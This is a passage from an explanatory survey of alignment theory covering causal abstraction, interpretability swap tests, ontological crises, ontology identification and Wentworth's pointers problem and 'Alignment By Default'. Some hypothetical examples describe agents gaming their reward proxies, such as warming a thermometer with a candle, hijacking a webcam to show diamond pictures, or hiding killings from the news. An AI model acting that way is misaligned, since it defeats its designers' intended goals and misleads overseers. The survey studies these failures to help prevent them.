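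In their main example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar affects the behaviour. The vertical bar doesn't, but a hidden factor produces the vertical bar and also affects the behaviour directly. Suppose the hidden factor is present half the time, that the basic chance of a press is 10%, and that the horizontal bar adds 50 percentage points and the hidden factor 30:

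| Bars in the image | Chance of a press if you find the image | Chance if you make the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal only | 60% | 75% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

The images fall into four predictive classes but only two causal ones. Chalupka and colleagues proved that you can almost always get the causal classes by merging predictive ones. An experimenter can therefore sort the images by observation first and then test one from each class. Exceptions require an exact coincidence. For example, if the bar and the hidden factor each added 40 points, images with only a horizontal bar and images with only a vertical one would both predict a press half the time, although their effects would differ.

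The theorem supports part of Wentworth's approach. A summary that keeps everything relevant to predicting something usually also keeps everything relevant to changing it, though it may keep more than a causal summary needs. Total cholesterol is not a counterexample, because it discards information that would improve the prediction. But Chalupka and colleagues start from a behaviour that someone has chosen, as Fisher started from a parameter.

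### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein and colleagues gave a general condition for two causal models to describe the same system. Let $\tau$ be a map that turns detailed states into high-level ones, and let $\omega$ translate each detailed intervention $i$ into a high-level one. The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed model if

$$\tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big) = P_H^{do(\omega(i))}$$

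for every allowed intervention. On the left, you intervene in the detailed model, work out the resulting probabilities and then summarise them. On the right, you translate the intervention first and use only the simpler model. The two routes must lead to the same place. Total cholesterol fails because both diets translate into the same high-level intervention but have different results.

The translation must also preserve the ordering of interventions. If you can turn one intervention into another by doing something more, as you can remove a second light bulb after removing the first, the same must be true of their translations.

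Rubenstein and colleagues proved that a causal model that uses averages is sometimes faithful. Suppose two springs feed two tanks. The first spring sends 70% of its water to one tank and 30% to the other, and the second sends 20% and 80%. Every extra litre from either spring adds one litre to the tanks, so the average in the tanks depends only on the average output of the springs. The theorem covers any linear system like this in which each input has the same total effect on the outputs. LDL and HDL can't be averaged because their effects are different, at 1 and −2.

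A survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), credits this work as a foundation of the formal theory. But Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that the condition is too easy to meet. We can picture one of their examples as two lamps. In model A, the second lamp copies the first, while in model B the lamps are independent. Suppose we can set only the first lamp in model A, and can only set both lamps to the same value in model B. If we match these interventions, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though one lamp controls the other only in model A.

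They fixed this by deriving the translation of interventions from the map between states. A detailed intervention translates into a high-level one only if both leave exactly the same high-level states possible. In their example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model records only each group's total of yes votes. Making everyone in a group vote yes fixes its total at 33, so this intervention has a translation. Making one person vote yes has no translation, because it leaves any total from 1 to 33 possible and no high-level intervention does that.

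Beckers and Halpern call the result a $\tau$-abstraction, and a strong one if every high-level intervention has a counterpart in the detailed model and the two models match under every intervention that can be translated. Sensible summaries can fail the strong version. Suppose you describe a moving object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, speed and height. If you fix only the mass, every combination of energies remains possible, so the intervention translates into doing nothing. Yet doubling the mass of a flying ball doubles both energies, so the energy model is faithful only if you rule out changing the mass alone.

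They expected the most useful version in practice to be constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable also has a separate group of detailed variables. They conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from some technical exceptions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples, so two models can agree under every intervention even if some high-level variables don't have a separate group of detailed variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a similar point about exact transformations. Because most useful simpler models are only roughly right, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the theory to cover them.

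### Both levels in one model

These definitions keep the two levels in separate models. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows why the simpler approach of drawing one causal graph with both the molecules of a gas and its temperature generally doesn't work.

Let $X$ be a list of numbers, $Y$ their average and $Z$ a noisy reading of the average. The list gives no further information about $Z$ once you know $Y$, and $Y$ gives none once you know the list, because the list determines it. The rules for reading independence off a causal graph allow both only if $Z$ has no connection to $X$ or $Y$. But $Z$ depends on $Y$, so no graph can represent exactly the independences that hold.

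Their alternative starts with a set of independent factors and treats every variable, at any level, as a function of them. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, with a refinement for cases where you already know something that links the factors. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this is true exactly when the variables are independent whatever probabilities you assign to the factors.

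Suppose two fair coins are tossed and $D$, their exclusive-or, records whether they differ. The history of the first toss is the toss itself, while the history of $D$ contains both tosses, so the two histories overlap. The first toss and $D$ still share no information, but only because the coins are fair. If the second coin instead landed heads 90% of the time, they would share 0.53 bits. Mutual information doesn't distinguish this accidental independence from structural independence, which requires that the histories not overlap.

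All functions of the factors have equal status in a factored space, which makes it convenient to put temperature and molecules in the same model. But as with Jaynes's rule, average energy then has no higher status than a scrambled function of the molecules. Sam Eisenstat, who co-wrote the paper, also developed condensation, which does at least rank sets of latents by how economical they are.

### Which maps does the world favour?

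Causal abstraction tests whether a proposed map between two models is faithful, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis is about which maps different minds will find when nobody proposes one. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. The detailed model is an exact transformation of itself, and deleting any variable that has no effects in the model also gives an exact transformation. In a model without feedback loops, you can repeat this deletion until only one variable is left, so faithfulness alone permits everything from the complete model to a single variable.

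Wentworth began close to this theory. In *What is Abstraction?* he wrote that he was mainly interested in cases where both the concrete and the abstract model are causal graphs and the abstractions "support large classes of causal counterfactuals". He also called natural abstractions a property of the territory, meaning the world rather than anyone's map of it, and he was looking for the selection rule that causal abstraction lacks.

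He soon found that the strictest requirement, agreement under every detailed intervention, was too strong for most real uses. Nobody expects fluid dynamics to work, for example, if someone pushes all the molecules in a region into one corner. One of his alternatives was to treat a high-level intervention as a random draw from the detailed states compatible with it. In the invented population above, raising someone's total cholesterol by 20 would then mean raising LDL by 18 and HDL by 2 on average, which adds 14 to the risk score. This gives "raise total cholesterol" a definite average effect, but that average is the wrong prediction for either diet. Draws from typical states work well only if real interventions also produce typical states. Heating a gas usually does, because collisions quickly randomize the molecular details, but changing a diet may not.

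Wentworth's later theory is mainly about probabilities. Neither condition on a natural latent involves interventions, and this loses some information. In the example of the two drawings, Alice copies her green lines and sends them to Bob. If Bob had drawn them first and Alice had copied his, the pictures would have the same joint distribution, and the green lines would still be the natural latent. But adding a green line to Alice's picture before any copying changes Bob's picture only if Alice drew first. Two agents who agree about every observation could match their concepts perfectly and still disagree about what happens when someone acts.

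The probabilistic conditions can still lead to the right causal variables. Suppose the parts of a system are separate drops of one person's blood, and only LDL and HDL matter. Both levels can be measured from any drop, and once they are known, one drop provides almost no further information about another. The pair is therefore close to a natural latent. Total cholesterol alone doesn't qualify, because two drops still share information about how the total divides into LDL and HDL. Doctors could therefore have used natural latents to learn that they should keep the two numbers separate, without any experiment on diets. In real blood, however, every drop also reveals the levels of thousands of other substances, and the conditions don't identify which ones affect the heart.

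### Algorithms inside neural networks

Neural networks are convenient for testing causal abstraction because researchers can measure and change every number inside them, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Researchers can't do that with a brain or an economy. In these tests, the network is the detailed model, and the simpler model is an algorithm that researchers think the network carries out.

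Suppose a network must decide whether, among four objects, the first two match if and only if the last two do. The proposed algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. Given A, A, B, C, it gets yes and no, so it outputs "false". Given D, E, F, F, it gets no for the first pair. A researcher runs the network on A, A, B, C but replaces the part that supposedly represents the first pair's answer with its value from a run on D, E, F, F. The algorithm would then compare no with no and output "true", so the network passes this test if it also outputs "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

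In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied this approach by looking for each of the algorithm's variables in a separate set of neurons. But networks often spread a variable over neurons that also carry other variables. If one neuron holds $x+y$ and another holds $x-y$, neither holds $x$ alone, but half their sum is $x$. A later method, distributed alignment search, therefore learns a rotation of the network's activity before making the swaps. Geiger and colleagues extended the formal theory to cover variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons. They also showed that many other interpretability methods fit into this theory, including activation steering, which changes a network's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity.

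The definition doesn't limit the map to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that each layer still contains the whole input and that, for any desired output, each layer has some state that produces it. Roughly, the map can then recover the inputs from the network's internal state, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select a state that makes the network give that answer. Because the map itself can compute the algorithm's answer, the match is no evidence about how the network works.

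Their experiments showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task matched language models with random weights 100% of the time. It also matched two small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

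This is the scrambling problem again, and testing with interventions doesn't remove it. Testing the map on new cases is one partial safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low. Universality similarly requires a translation between minds that is simple enough that people can learn it from some examples and use it on others.

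*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that restricting maps to linear ones isn't enough. Its hypothetical example adds a neuron to a language model that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Suppose the neuron reads −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", while a separate direction in the network reads −1 for a singular verb and +1 for a plural one. With a singular verb, the two readings sum to −3 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". If we replace the sum for "the man" with the sum for "the woman" and keep the difference between the readings fixed, each reading rises by 2. The verb reading goes from −1 to +1, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". Gender now appears to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses it that way.

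The same paper reports such spurious features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, found with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. An algorithm must therefore pass the swap test to be a faithful description, but passing is not sufficient.

The test also depends on which interpretations people propose. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so the interesting candidates must come from outside the circuit. Muratore and Mathis explain in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) that, in practice, researchers write the algorithm before they study the network. Their method doesn't require an algorithm, only a specification of which answers a variable can produce and which one each intervention should give. It does about as well as the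 standard method on a common benchmark without needing correct answers for training. But a person still decides which variable to look for, so finding it would show that the network can represent a human concept, not that the network would have picked out that concept unprompted.

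## Ontological crises: goals stated in a discarded model of the world

A learning agent can face the problem of matching two of its own models, because its new model of the world may have different parts from its old one. An agent's ontology is the set of entities and states it uses to model the world. If its goal refers to things in an ontology it has replaced with a better one, the agent is in an ontological crisis. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

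His example is an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined. The new model may not include atoms, so the agent can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal, even though the region is as warm as before.

One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to define the goal by what the agent senses, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy, which the agent may try to manipulate. For example, an agent whose goal was a thermometer reading of 20 °C could leave the room cold and warm the thermometer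 with a candle.

### Translating a goal

De Blanc worked with finite-state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state alone determines the probabilities of what the agent senses. A utility function gives each state a number for how good it is.

To carry the old utilities over, he used a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. The utility of a new state $s$ is then an average over the old states $o$:

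$$U_{new}(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o|s)\,U_{old}(o)$$

De Blanc wanted this map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models differ only in their labels, the map should match each state to its counterpart, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to such a match. He expected the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

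He therefore added a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones, and looked for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. To use the old model to predict an action's result in the new one, you translate the current state with $\phi$, work out what the action does in the old model, and translate the result back with $\psi$. The answer should be close to the new model's prediction. This resembles the two-route test for causal abstraction, except that de Blanc applied it in both directions and allowed errors.

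He measured the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of bits wasted by someone who codes outcomes for a distribution $Q$ when the true distribution is $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If a coin is fair and you think it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.74 bits. It is zero if the two distributions match, and infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen.

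Let $T^a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and let $A$ hold the probabilities of what the agent senses in each state, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The best maps minimise

$$\sum_a D(T_1^a\,\|\,\psi T_0^a \phi) + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + \sum_a D(T_0^a\,\|\,\phi T_1^a\psi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

where each $D$ adds up the divergences for all starting states. The first two terms measure how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse.

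### The corridor

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A simple hill-climbing program, which started from random maps and kept making small improvements, got stuck at several different solutions. In the best of ten runs, the map from new cells to old ones was almost exactly what a person might draw. The last two columns below show the translated utilities for de Blanc's goal and for another that he didn't consider:

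| New cell | Old cell | Goal: right end | Goal: second cell from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end is unchanged. The other goal becomes slightly less precise, because the middle cell now counts as half a success, but the agent would still go to the second cell.

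The simulation is much less accurate than the translated goal. In the new model, a step left from the middle cell always leads to the second cell. In the old model, the agent starts in the second or third cell with equal probability, so the step takes it to the first or second. The map back sends the old second cell to the new second cell only 72% of the time. The old model therefore gives the right answer with probability about $0.5 \times 0.72$, or roughly 35% using unrounded figures, which adds 1.5 bits to the error.

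The map preserves the right end of the corridor because the agent can see it. If the map sent the new right end to an old cell that looks different, the sensor error would be infinite. This makes the corridor an easy test, since the goal "see the right end" would have worked just as well, and de Blanc had rejected goals defined by what the agent sees.

Goals about things the agent can't see are harder to translate into a new model. Suppose the agent believes there are two rooms that look identical, with a button that takes it from one to the other, and it wants to be in the first. If its new model also has two identical rooms, de Blanc's error is zero whether the map matches the old first room with the new first room or the new second one, but the two maps give opposite goals. This is like Quine's textbook with "electron" and "molecule" swapped, except that here the agent has to act on one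 version.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones. It covers only finite-state models, and he acknowledged that it is impractical for large ones. The corridor example needs two maps with 20 entries each, but a model of 20 on-off switches has about a million states, so each map between two such models would have about a trillion entries. He also left open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, the two models use different time steps, or the models are continuous.

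### Crises in people

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes as input a list of those objects with their shapes and colours. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes.

People know that the world is made of particles and yet care about pain, friends and themselves, none of which appear in particle physics. Dai suggested that they avoid the robot's problem by keeping the everyday model, never translating their values, and using physics only when a particular task needs it. For example, an engineer can calculate how much heat a house loses without deciding which movements of particles amount to feeling cold.

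Dai thought this clever but doubted that it would work in a future where minds can merge or exist in vast numbers of copies. Someone who wants to give everybody's views equal weight would have to decide, for instance, whether a person with a thousand copies gets one vote or a thousand. Dai also suggested that human values may have no principled translation, because the models behind them evolved piecemeal. A reader objected that there are more likely to be too many acceptable translations than none.

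Another commenter on Dai's post argued that everyday values already refer to the physical world. Some process in the brain turns the world into a person's picture of it, so you can apply that process to any physical state and evaluate the resulting picture by the person's values. This would work for the robot, whose old vision system could still find coins in a world made of particles. But it would also preserve the vision system's mistakes, so if the robot mistook foil-wrapped chocolates for money, a house full of chocolate would satisfy its goal.

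LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* page gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagreed, because the believer's old world is much more like a world of people and matter without gods than like a world of particles. A reader answered that someone who derives every duty from God's wishes would be left with no duties. The reader has a point, since a small change to a model can badly damage a goal that depends on the part that changed.

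### Goals that splinter

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that researchers study the move from one imperfect model to the next, without assuming a perfect model at the end. Both physics and morals have gone through many such moves. One example in Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" Models* is someone who was both a Croatian communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. These loyalties were compatible then but came into conflict when Yugoslavia broke up.

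Armstrong says a goal splinters when it has several natural extensions to the new model that match on all the old cases but differ on new ones. Suppose a factory rewards a machine for every red object it finds, and all the red objects are smooth. Once the machine's model includes texture, "find red things" and "find smooth things" both fit its past rewards, but a red, furry object satisfies only the first. De Blanc's corridor has the same ambiguity, because "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same cell in the old model and different cells in the new one. He conceded that the second reading was just about plausible.

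De Blanc's method gives an answer in such cases without warning. Armstrong would have the agent notice the disagreement and then act cautiously or ask a person. This seems safer, but it requires counting only "natural" extensions of the goal. Otherwise every goal splinters, since "find red things except the one on the top shelf" also fits the past if that shelf has always been empty. Armstrong appealed to simplicity to exclude such extensions, but simplicity depends on the language used, as Goodman's problem shows.

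Asking a person is only possible if somebody notices the problem. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces a 2011 table in which Armstrong ranked crises by danger. In his ranking, an agent that can no longer understand the world at all is harmless, and the most dangerous crisis is a change that adds a lot of noise to the goal, because people would struggle to detect it.

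### Goals with nothing to refer to

Some concepts have no counterpart in the better model. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asked what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The person doesn't just want to believe that the ghosts are happy, but there are no ghosts for the AI to help. He argued that human values are functions of latent variables in people's models of the world, and that some of these variables may correspond to nothing outside those models.

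De Blanc's method can't report that a thing doesn't exist, because $\phi$ must turn every new state into probabilities over old ones. Suppose an agent believes that souls are happy after it lights incense and unhappy after it doesn't, with no visible sign either way. Its new model has no souls, so the two old states become one. Let $p$ be the probability that the map gives to "happy" in that state. The new model can't simulate the effect of lighting incense or of leaving it unlit, from either starting state, so the total error is

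$$2\log_2\frac{1}{p} + 2\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This error is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 4 bits. The souls then count as half happy whatever the agent does, so the goal no longer affects its choices. That may be a reasonable result, but the 4-bit error is the only sign that the agent has lost its goal.

The outcome is worse if the old model also links the souls to something visible. Suppose that in the old model the room is smoky exactly when the souls are happy, and the new model contains the smoke but no souls. The two models then have the same structure, so de Blanc's error is zero. His map turns "make the souls happy" into "fill the room with smoke", and the agent keeps lighting incense even though it no longer believes in the souls.

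People disagree about what to do in such cases. A reader of *The Pointers Problem* imagined a society that justifies almost all its morals by the happiness of its ancestors' ghosts. If people there stopped believing in ghosts, they might drop those morals, keep them for other reasons, or honour the ancestors in a more abstract sense. The right response depends on what they would endorse on reflection, so two models and a map between them can't determine it.

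A discarded concept may also have a successor for some purposes and not for others. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston and that a flame went out once the surrounding air was full of it. If a mine's owners told an agent to keep phlogiston out of the air so that the lamps would stay lit, it could switch to keeping up the oxygen level. If they had told it to bottle pure phlogiston, it would have no modern goal to switch to. The philosopher John Worrall found a similar partial continuity in the history of optics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as waves in a solid ether gave way to James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic field, but important parts of it carried over.

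Pärnpuu discusses an agent built to fight disease by killing witches. The agent eventually learns that killing them makes no difference. Witches have no connection to bacteria like the one phlogiston has to oxygen. But if the designers also told the agent to judge its success by the amount of disease, it has a reason to give up on witches and look for the real causes. A goal is therefore safer if it states its purpose as well as the means.

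### Concepts chosen to survive

De Blanc starts from a goal stated in an old model and looks for its translation into a new one. He imagines designers could do this in advance for every model the agent might adopt, but they would have to write down all those models. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests choosing concepts that any good later model is likely to contain, even if nobody has thought of that model yet.

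An agent that equates temperature with the motion of atoms will misjudge very cold solids, because in quantum physics their atoms keep moving even at absolute zero. The agent could instead define temperature as the information shared by separate parts of the gas in a room, which is close to a natural latent. A quantum model must also account for this shared information, so it needs a variable that contains it. A goal stated in terms of temperature can then still apply after the agent completely changes its view of what matter is made of.

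Wentworth and Lorell propose that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will carry over into future theories, as Newtonian gravity carries over into general relativity. The old and new theories take the place of the two agents in their translation theorem, so the theorem applies only if both theories make the same predictions about the parts of the world concerned.

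The requirement of equal predictions is a serious limitation, because agents usually change models when the old one has predicted something wrongly. In the corridor, three steps from the left end reach the right end in the old model but not in the new one. The theorem covers only those parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly or nearly correctly. That includes gas at room temperature for most purposes, but the theorem does not apply to a goal about the outcome that refuted the old theory.

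The theorem also doesn't distinguish the happiness of souls from smoke that always goes with it. If the smoke is visible from both ends of the room, then "the souls are happy" is a natural latent over the two views, and it survives the change of model, but only as information about smoke. A soul that leaves no observable trace can't be a natural latent, except in the trivial case where its state never varies. An agent could therefore learn before any crisis that a goal about such souls is at risk, which it couldn't learn from de Blanc's method.

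Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested another way to prepare in a review of *The Pointers Problem*. The designers define the goal in a deliberately vague model, and the agent may consider only theories that come with a map back to that model, so the goal has a meaning in every theory the agent can adopt. But the vague model never changes, so the agent can never accept a true theory that doesn't fit it.

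Wentworth doesn't expect every human concept to survive. In the comments under his post, he wrote that a good method should report an error for something like ghosts, and that such errors would be fairly rare if natural abstractions work as he thinks. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he put the probability of Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view, on which natural abstraction fails, at about 10–20%.

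Nothing in these texts shows that Wentworth drew on de Blanc. Neither *The Pointers Problem* nor Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper cites him. Wentworth took the name of the problem from posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, and said he came to the problem itself through economists' work on why firms exist. That work led him to notice that people sometimes can't tell how good an outcome was even in hindsight, and then to consider values that depend on latent variables. Kosoy pointed out in a review that the problem is similar to de Blanc's, except that de Blanc has one agent changing its model, while Wentworth has an AI trying to serve a person whose model differs from its own. However, LessWrong had linked to de Blanc's paper in May 2011, and "ontological crisis" became a familiar term there, so Wentworth may well have known the idea even if he didn't start from it.

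## Ontology identification: finding a concept inside a learned world model

De Blanc's method starts from two models written out as tables, so the agent knows what it has to match. People who give a goal to a learned system usually have no such table for its model, and don't know what entities the model contains or how it stores them. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a stated goal refers to in a world model that isn't known in advance. Unlike an ontological crisis, it can arise before the system has revised its model.

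### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because people can define it precisely, as carbon in which each atom bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. He counted any nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom, and the program's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

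Nobody can define human values as precisely as diamond. The diamond example avoids this difficulty, and assuming unlimited computing power avoids another, so any remaining difficulty must have a different source. *Ontology identification problem*, a companion article on Arbital, lists two things the programmers might not know: what carbon is ultimately made of, and how the program's model represents it. Even programmers who knew all of physics might not know the second.

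The article first considers a version of AIXI, the reward-maximising agent, that treats every program below a certain length and running time as a hypothesis about the world. Each program takes in the agent's actions and predicts what the agent's webcam will show, and the agent gives more weight to programs that predict well. The programmers understand the output because it has the format of webcam data, but they know nothing about the programs' inner workings. One successful program might simulate every atom in the room in some unknown format, and another might simulate a distant civilisation whose superintelligence works out the predictions, so no general rule would count the diamonds in both.

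Asking for pictures of diamonds avoids this, since the format of a picture is known. But the agent could then get a perfect score by taking control of its webcam and feeding it pictures of diamonds, just as it could meet a goal about a thermometer's reading by holding a candle to the thermometer.

The programmers could instead fix the format in advance. Suppose they know about atoms but not what atoms are made of, and they allow only models that consist of atoms. To measure diamond, the program counts the carbon atoms, labelled type 6, that have exactly four type-6 neighbours. This works until the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation the format still allows is that the agent lives in a universe of indivisible atoms, where a giant computer simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds outside the simulation, and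 it is unclear what it would do in our world.

Allowing models made of quarks doesn't help if the goal still counts only indivisible carbon. Let $p$ be the probability that the universe consists of indivisible atoms, and $c$ the fixed score that every other universe receives. The expected score of an action $a$ is

$$p\,E[U \mid a,\ \text{atoms}] + (1-p)\,c$$

The second term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses as if $p$ were 1, even if $p$ is one in a billion. Programmers today would write the definition in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about those for less than a century and may yet discover something more fundamental.

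People handled the same discovery easily. Chemists decided that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital's article calls this step rebinding and lists no candidate formula for it, though De Blanc's method is an attempt at one. Rebinding can also involve a choice of values. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts towards its goal. Arbital compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter, once people know that minds are made of parts and that chimpanzees have some of them.

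A realistic machine couldn't model the whole world atom by atom. It would model wings when reasoning about aerodynamics and atoms when reasoning about chemistry, so it would need what the article calls a multi-level map. When the article was written, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps, even with infinite computing power. The machine would probably face the ontology identification problem early, because it would find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics.

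An agent that is unsure what its goal means could ask its programmers, but it has to find them first, and a goal that describes programmers as made of indivisible atoms fails in the same way as one that describes diamonds like that. A commenter objected that whatever method taught the system what a programmer is should keep working when the system's model of physics changes. The commenter later argued that the whole problem was an artefact of the example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into a model, which everyone agrees is hopeless for human values. This is a fair criticism of the atom-counting agent, but it doesn't show how to interpret an unfamiliar model. The commenter also accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

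Arbital's more promising suggestion is to restrict the agent to models that people can search, such as networks of causes and effects. The programmers could then look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for something that fits a description of carbon, such as a unit that binds to four others like it in a tetrahedron. But a picture has many causes, including the lamp and the photographer, and a description helps only if the programmers can guess roughly how the model represents carbon. The network might also simulate another program that is as hard to read as an unrestricted model.

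The article raises the hope that the simplest model that predicts well, if written in a rich enough language, will already contain diamond as a natural category, say number 803,844, so the programmers will only have to find it. This is the universality claim applied to a single concept, but the article gives no reason to expect it to be true.

### Learned concepts and many levels

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, made ontology identification part of its agenda. In a 2015 technical report on realistic world models, Nate Soares discussed ontology identification alongside the problem of how an agent can infer a universe that contains the agent itself.

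Kaj Sotala's *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI*, from the same year, reviewed evidence from psychology that the brain forms its concepts by a fairly small set of rules, and suggested that an AI built to use similar rules could learn similar concepts. This is close to the universality claim but weaker, because the AI would be designed to form concepts as people do. Sotala also saw obstacles, including how far human concepts depend on having a body and living among other people.

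In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world and can't hold a complete model of it, so it has to use high-level objects such as tables and relate them to lower levels. Demski and Garrabrant called this the problem of multi-level world models. Wentworth used their language a year later in *What is Abstraction?*, where he wanted models that contain a table, the pieces it is built from and the atoms in those pieces. An agent should be able to move between these levels consistently, for example by predicting from the table's material whether it is safe to sit on.

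### The pointers problem

Wentworth's next step was to look at the model of the person who has the goal. *The Pointers Problem* represents that person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world, who chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$E[u(X) \mid do(a)]$$

Here $u$ is the person's utility and $X$ includes latent variables, such as whether a stranger is happy. The person calculates only the expectation, but wants $u$ itself to be high. The model can include people the person will never think about, because it fills in details only when needed.

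Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible futures and asks which is best. One future has a hundred murders, all reported in the news, and another has a thousand unreported ones. The person will probably prefer the second, so an AI that learns from such answers learns to keep killings out of the news. Wentworth considered having the person rank the AI's actions instead, but nobody can predict all the effects of an action, and some actions don't fit the person's model of the world. A medieval farmer, for example, could hardly have ranked plans for genetic engineering. Watching what people do doesn't solve the problem, because we can't infer from their choices how much they value the happiness of those whom their choices never affect.

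The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define "corresponds". Until this is solved, an AI that uses the person's model inherits its mistakes, but if the AI uses its own model, the things the person cares about may not be defined in it.

Wentworth thought some latent variables clearly do have counterparts. An alien with a very different model of the world would still notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. If the hypothesis is right, natural abstractions are the latent variables with counterparts that a pointer can refer to.

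### Alignment by default

Wentworth had already considered in *Alignment By Default* (2020) what would follow if human values were among those cases. He argued that ordinary machine learning might then produce an AI that shares human values without any special effort, and he put the chance at about 10%. The argument has five steps:

1. A model that predicts people well enough contains their values in some form. A simulation of every molecule in a person would predict everything that the person's values lead them to do.
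2. Containing the values isn't enough, because someone still has to locate them. The same is true of trees in a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest.
3. Neural networks trained to predict often represent trees simply, for example by the activity of one neuron. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, and that a system too small to track every molecule needs such summaries.
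4. "Human" is a natural abstraction too, and values are part of what it summarises, as branching patterns are part of what "tree" summarises. He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of predictive system would end up with a simple representation of human values.
5. Developers then train the network further on imperfect data about what people want. Because it already represents human values, it may score well by using them directly. He gave this a 10–20% chance, provided that the fourth step holds.

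Multiplying the last two figures gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate. He roughly halved that estimate for the long term, when AI systems design their own successors.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and a good deal of evidence supports the third, at least for visible objects. The fourth relies on an analogy. People can see how a tree branches, but they have to infer one another's values from behaviour, and they often disagree about their own. Wentworth later explained that he had meant the 70% to cover the things people care about, such as trees and other people, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction.

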